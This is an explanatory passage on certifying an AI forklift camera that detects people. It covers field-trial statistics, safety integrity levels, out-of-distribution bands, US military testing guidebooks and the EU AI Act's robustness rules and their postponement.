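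The field trial is too short to test rare conditions as thoroughly as the laboratory does. A condition with 500 encounters a year would occur about 125 times during the trial, and even with no misses, the trial would rule out only miss rates above 2.4%. The trial is better at finding conditions missing from the profile. If the reviewers find no miss with an unlisted cause, the warehouse can be 95% confident that such causes account for at most about 12 misses a year. This limit applies only to winter, so reviewers continue to check a sample of encounters through the summer.

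The report identifies the exact trained weights, the camera model and the camera's height on the truck. For each condition it gives the limits, the numbers of trials, volunteers and misses, and any departures from the plan. It also breaks down the misses by clothing and posture, because an average could hide a complete failure to detect people in white suits.

To address the problem Ståhl and Romani describe, the specification requires each truck to save ten seconds of video, the light reading and the software version whenever anyone brakes hard. An investigator could then play the video back through the network to see whether it missed the person.

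### When to test again

The warehouse and the maker agree in advance which changes require new tests, when neither is in a hurry to install an update.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New trained weights, however small the change | All eight tests on recordings, then a month of field checks |
| New camera model or lens | All eight tests with new recordings |
| Camera moved to a different height or truck | Distance checks and the two tests with people stepping out |
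| New lamps or uniforms | The tests they affect, with new recordings |
| New site | The deployment profile, then tests for any condition outside the old limits |
| More than 1% of encounters in a month below 20 lux | The light limit and all three dim-dock tests |
| More misses in field checks than the table allows | Slow running in the affected area until engineers find the cause |

A computer can run thousands of recorded walks overnight, which makes frequent updates practical. The laboratory replaces a third of the recordings every year so developers don't gradually tune the network to the same volunteers.

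### Safety integrity levels

The warehouse needs a way to judge whether a miss rate of 0.17% is low enough. Engineers in many industries use *safety integrity levels* for this, like the car industry's levels B and D. The most general scheme is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The failure rates below are Lohn's approximate figures, and the other columns show how much failure-free operation would demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence.

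| Level | Highest failure rate per hour | Hours needed | Highest failure rate per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Aviation's strictest level allows roughly one failure in a billion hours.

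The camera's rating depends on which scale its maker uses. A miss rate of 0.17% per encounter would satisfy level 2 on the per-use scale. But IEC 61508 reserves that scale for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and each truck has more than one encounter an hour. On the hourly scale, 172 misses in 80,000 hours is about one every 465 hours, more than 200 times the maximum rate for level 1. Advertising "level 2 performance" would therefore mean little unless the maker named the scale.

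Lohn points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts. If drivers overlook one in 1,000 of the people the camera misses, truck and driver together would miss someone about twice in a million hours, which meets level 1. But dim light also makes it harder for drivers to see. If they overlook one person in 20 in the three dim conditions, the combined rate rises to about three in 100,000 hours, which no longer meets level 1. Drivers may also look behind them less once they trust the camera, a form of *automation bias*.

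A second camera wouldn't help much if mist covered both lenses. The radio tags would be a better addition because they work in the dark, although they can't protect a visitor who isn't wearing one.

Some engineers object to putting failure rates on software. Lohn quotes DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they would for random hardware failures. Software fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. In a warehouse where 40% of encounters took place in dim light and the rest in good light, the same camera at its limits would miss 0.46% of people instead of 0.17%. A list of miss rates by condition could therefore be accurate for both warehouses, which a single level printed on the box can't be.

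### Levels based on distance from the training data

Lohn's bands for out-of-distribution inputs, described in the first section, would add another set of levels. The scheme might look like this, with invented figures for the warehouse.

| Band | Encounters a year | Acceptable miss rate | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| Near | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Somewhat out-of-distribution | 1,800 | 5% | 90 |
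| Far | 180 | 25% | 45 |
| Very far | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The bands are attractive because they cover everything, including conditions nobody thought to list. The certifier also has to acknowledge that a system will do worse on strange inputs. In this example, the three outer bands contain 2% of encounters but nearly half the misses.

The unsolved problem is how to measure the distance. Lohn mentions several mathematical measures, including the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the number of standard deviations between an input and the average, adjusted for correlations. Suppose the certifier describes each picture by two uncorrelated quantities, brightness (average 100, standard deviation 20) and contrast (average 50, standard deviation 10). A picture of a worker in dim light, with a brightness of 40 and a contrast of 50, has a distance of 3. A picture of a worker in white overalls kneeling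 in front of a white wall could have a distance of 0, if its overall brightness and contrast are average, even though the network may well miss this worker and detect the one in dim light.

Adding more features would help only if the certifier knew which ones mattered. Distances based on the network's own internal values would change whenever the developers retrained it, and an input that counts as near for one maker's network might count as far for another's. Defining distance by how much accuracy falls would be circular, because "far" inputs would just be those on which the system does badly.

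Lohn suspects that the most useful bands may be qualitative, like the car industry's grades for how easily a driver can control a failure. Two certifiers could then disagree about whether a new uniform is "near" or "somewhat" out-of-distribution. In the table above, moving 1,000 encounters from one band to the other would add 40 permitted misses a year.

His own example from speech recognition suggests a simpler approach, which is to report error rates for named conditions. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 got 7.9% of words wrong for American and Canadian accents and 22.9% for Indian accents. Human listeners got 4.9% and 22.2% wrong. A buyer in Mumbai can use the figure for Indian accents without knowing how far those accents are from the training data. Named conditions can't cover unexpected inputs, so a distance measure could still be useful for flagging unusual ones for a reviewer.

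### Should anyone fix the levels?

The warehouse's limits of 20 lux and 40% contrast come from its own records. If a standards body had set a single dim-light level of 50 lux, a camera could pass the test and still miss people on this dock. If it had chosen 1 lux, makers might have to add infrared lamps that most warehouses don't need, much as the old humidity tests led manufacturers to design for the test chamber.

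Fixed lists can also be expensive. A list of 40 required conditions, each with a 1% limit and two permitted misses, would take 25,120 trials. A small maker might not be able to afford that, and most of the results would be irrelevant to any one buyer.

But writing a specification like this one takes months and needs a buyer with some power over the maker. A business with three forklifts can't put radio tags on its staff for a year and negotiate eight miss rates. It will buy a camera with a label, and if makers choose their own levels, the cheapest way to earn the label is to test in good light with volunteers in bright vests. Careful makers then have trouble showing that their cameras are better.

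A standard can get many of the benefits of both approaches by fixing a menu of severities and letting users choose from it. Cameras might have light classes of 200, 50, 20 and 5 lux, and contrast classes of 80%, 40% and 20%, with an X for any test the maker skipped, as in DO-160. The small business could measure the light on its dock with a cheap meter and choose a class. Makers would have to state the miss rate next to the class, because "20 lux" means little if the camera misses one person in ten.

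A menu of levels works less well for clothing or posture, which have no natural steps. A standards body could publish a list of outfits and poses, but makers would train on the list, as developers have done with image corruptions. An independent laboratory could keep some outfits secret and change them every year. Results from different years would then be harder to compare, but the label would be harder to earn by tuning to the test.

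### The Pentagon's guidebooks

The US military has not yet set the levels for AI either. It published guidebooks on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and autonomous systems in September 2025, both of which offer advice to test teams. The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), states that it "is not a directive" and does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. Each programme still has to choose its own severities, sample sizes and pass criteria.

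They do set out a common approach to gathering evidence. For example, the AI guidebook recommends *data cards* and *model cards*, short documents that describe where the training data came from, what the model is for and what its known weaknesses are. A laboratory testing the forklift camera could use them to see which outfits were rare in the training data and test those more heavily.

The autonomy guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions. One of its suggestions is *task-based certification*, in which a system earns approval for one task at a time, as human operators do during training. The forklift camera might first get approval for aisles in good light, then for the dock by day, and for the dock at night only after more testing. The certifier would withhold approval for any task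 that lacked enough evidence. The guidebook also says that realistic scenarios take a lot of work to develop and that judging complex tasks can be partly subjective.

Lohn also considers licensing AI as an operator but doubts it will be practical soon. One difference is that human operators vary, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Twenty forklifts with the same trained weights would all miss the same white suit. But one thorough test would also cover all 20, whereas nobody could examine 20 drivers in such detail.

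### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by making robustness a legal duty. Article 15 of its AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Makers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings, and may use backup or fail-safe plans. Slowing a forklift to 3 km/h when the light fails would be one such plan.

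The article doesn't define "appropriate", so the details depend largely on *harmonised standards*. The law presumes that a system conforming to them meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Makers must therefore ensure their systems are robust, but there is no harmonised standard yet for testing robustness. Even a finished standard might specify only methods and reporting, leaving each maker to choose the severities.

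The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the duty in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules, including Article 15, will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The same regulation removes machinery, including forklifts, from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The European Union's stated reason is that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

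Ståhl and Romani object that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how completely its safeguards will carry over. They also argue that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one. Their concern is reasonable, since the Commission hasn't yet written the detailed requirements. But the regulation gives the Commission a deadline and a list of articles the requirements must reflect, including Article 15.

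Makers may also try to avoid the duty by describing a camera as a convenience. Under the amended Act, AI used only for non-safety purposes such as user assistance or convenience doesn't count as a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A camera that brakes for people clearly qualifies. A camera that only sounds a chime and comes with a warning that drivers must always look behind them is a less clear case, because its maker could argue that a missed person leaves the driver no worse off than without the camera. That argument is weaker if drivers have come to rely on the chime. A field trial could measure this by recording how often they look back with and without it.
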